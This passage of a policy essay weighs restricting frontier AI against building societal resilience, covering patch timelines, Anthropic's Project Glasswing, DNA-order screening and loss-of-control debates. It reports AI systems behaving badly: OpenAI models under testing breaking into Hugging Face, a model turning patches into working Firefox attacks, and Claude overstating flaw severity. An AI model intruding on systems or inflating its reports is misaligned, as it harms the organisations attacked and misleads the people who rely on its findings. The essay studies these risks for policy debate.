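The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, they argue that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and only the person requesting it knows which. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest marketers, so the main defences have to be in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

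Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They also fear that restrictions would escalate, because a government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to control open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

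They point out that, for years, programs have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unexpected inputs until it crashes. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders have better access to their own systems and more money for testing. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a skilled person usually has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, while GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox by itself.

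Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet. They also accept that restricting the most advanced models may help for a short time, so their position is closer to Toner's than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

### Is the head start long enough?

In cybersecurity, the developer of a new model can help others adapt by giving it to the makers of important software before releasing it more widely. The software makers use the model to search their own code for flaws, people check the results and write patches, and users install them. This head start is useful only if users install the patches before attackers have an equally good model.

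Several of these periods have been measured. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the repair times that the credit-rating firm Moody's calculated. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for defenders, gives the time needed to write a patch.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
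| Writing a patch for a serious flaw | 2 weeks on average |
| Usual wait before publishing an unrepaired flaw | 90 days |
| Median repair time for flaws that attackers are known to use | 87 days |
| Median repair time for other flaws | 107 days |

In a good case, a developer writes a patch in two weeks and a typical organisation installs it 87 days later. The total is a little over three months, just under the shortest lag. If the developer needs the full 90 days and the organisation takes 107, the total is six and a half months, slightly less than the longest lag. Even then, about half the flaws would still be open, because these are medians. Neither total includes the time a flaw waits before somebody checks it.

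Moody's used data from February 2026, so organisations may have sped up since. But many serious flaws stay open for a long time. In *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, Zorz (2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the open serious flaws at 1,293 firms were past that age. This figure makes repairs look slower than they usually are because it leaves out flaws that firms repaired quickly, but an attacker needs only the flaws that remain open.

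Attackers also move faster than most organisations. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on such patches. Finding and repairing more flaws can therefore increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install updates.

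### What has Project Glasswing achieved?

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access to Claude Mythos Preview. If open-weight models followed at their usual pace, they would match Mythos Preview's hacking skills between August and November, although such a large jump may take longer to copy.

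After a month, about 50 partners in the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The project later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Progress there has been much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted:

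| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had issued 629 patches, covering about 12% of the flaws reported to them and under 2% of all the flaws the models had found. Many of the reports were recent. More than half had gone straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some won't need a patch. These figures don't show how many users have installed the patches.

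Critics think the true record is worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually. Two months earlier, the security firm had noticed a similar mismatch between the ledger and Anthropic's headline count (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Over those two months, repairs nearly stalled in the ledger, which gained 15 fixes, but continued steadily in the headline count, which rose by 208. By either count, repairs are far behind discovery, since the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws over the same period.

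Many of the findings are also less serious than Claude rated them. Claude rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for confirmed findings is compatible with this, because it covers only the flaws that outside firms checked and includes bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

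VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the patches may have arrived in time. Outsiders can't tell from the data Anthropic has published, and this is security expert Bruce Schneier's main complaint (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

The shortage of people is less disputed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October the company introduced a scanner that sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). This moves some of Anthropic's backlog to the volunteers who maintain those projects. Companies using a public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could pay people to do the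 work and didn't have to coordinate with outsiders. Paying maintainers would probably make software safer sooner than finding another 10,000 flaws.

### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a model can help after an attack. The intruders were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work because, in the company's words, such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026).

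The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) explains that this let the team study the malicious code without safety restrictions. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)).

The team used the Chinese model to reconstruct events after containing the intrusion, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), although some headlines suggested that the model had fought off the attack. The case shows that a defender can benefit from a model that isn't the best available, if the model is ready and the defender controls it, but not that GLM-5.2 could have stopped two stronger models.

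A hosted model with fewer safeguards could have done the same job. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so it would need to join beforehand. It might also prefer not to send its passwords to another company.

### Controls outside AI

Some defences don't involve AI at all. Someone who wants to make a virus with AI's help may still need DNA, which people usually get by sending a sequence to a company that manufactures it. The company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It therefore doesn't depend on restricting AI, which anyone can copy, but it does depend on DNA being a physical product that relatively few companies make.

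Screening of DNA orders is incomplete. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen orders voluntarily and are usually estimated to have about 80% of the market. An attacker needs only one supplier from the rest. Screening can also fail where it exists. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let some customers avoid suppliers.

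In 2024 the US government introduced rules that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. The rules didn't cover private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Requiring every DNA supplier and every maker of benchtop synthesis machines to screen would cover more buyers, but other countries would need similar rules because DNA is easy to mail.

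AI can also weaken screening. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, but a few suppliers can install them far more quickly than thousands of hospitals can.

Toner would add stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many strains. These would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so they are worth having even if AI helps terrorists very little.

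### Where adaptation falls short

Defence is much harder in biology than in software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise one until 11 months later. Those 11 months are longer than any recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If AI helped somebody release a new pathogen, the first months of defence would depend on masks, testing and whatever else governments had bought in advance.

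Adaptation also reaches poorer institutions late. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call it important but insufficient, and worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Moody's expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as AI makes attacks cheaper, because criminals can then profit from victims who weren't previously worth the effort. Anthropic has started to address part of this by working with 11 firms that protect industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). But a school with no security staff needs someone to install updates more than it needs a better way to find flaws.

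Time is another constraint. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make existing public models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

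The deepest disagreement is about AI far more capable than the people overseeing it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this risk, because people's long experience of adapting to dangerous tools doesn't extend to machines smarter than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would help, since secure infrastructure resists an attack whether a person or an AI system starts it. They regard catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals as speculative, and expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones.

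The Hugging Face break-in counts against that last expectation. OpenAI was still testing the models when they did real damage, and nobody had trusted them with an important decision. Hugging Face contained that intrusion, but a much more capable system might use flaws unknown to defenders. Remedies also assume that people stay in charge. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing an AI system from its role, which is possible only while somebody has the power to do it. Adaptation is therefore a poor substitute for limits on frontier AI if the main fear is losing control.

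### Do limits and adaptation compete?

Bernardi and colleagues present restriction and defence as complements, and in cybersecurity they clearly are. Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare, and their defences reduce the damage once the model is out. Glasswing depends on a usage restriction, because partners have a head start only while Anthropic withholds the model from everyone else. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) likewise proposes defensive AI as an addition to export controls.

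Restricting AI models and building resilience conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spreading these models makes society more resilient, but admit that it could be disastrous if superintelligence is a real danger. They doubt that a compromise between the two views will work. A ban on publishing models as capable as GLM-5.2 might have slowed some attackers, but it would also have taken away the model Hugging Face used. Toner's short delays avoid some of this conflict because defenders eventually get the model too, but the delays don't help a defender who needs it sooner.

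A simpler conflict is over money. Climate policy has to divide its budget between cutting emissions and preparing for their effects, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% goes to preparation. AI policy faces a similar choice, since an engineer who designs tamper-proof chips can't spend the same hours securing a hospital. But the costs fall on different people, because AI companies bear most of the cost of a limit on releases, while taxpayers would have to fund better security for schools.

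Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. This makes limits more attractive to politicians. The US government took Fable 5 offline with one letter, but it could not patch every hospital's computers that way. If a government restricts a model without paying for that patching, its hospitals may be just as vulnerable when an equivalent model is published a few months later.
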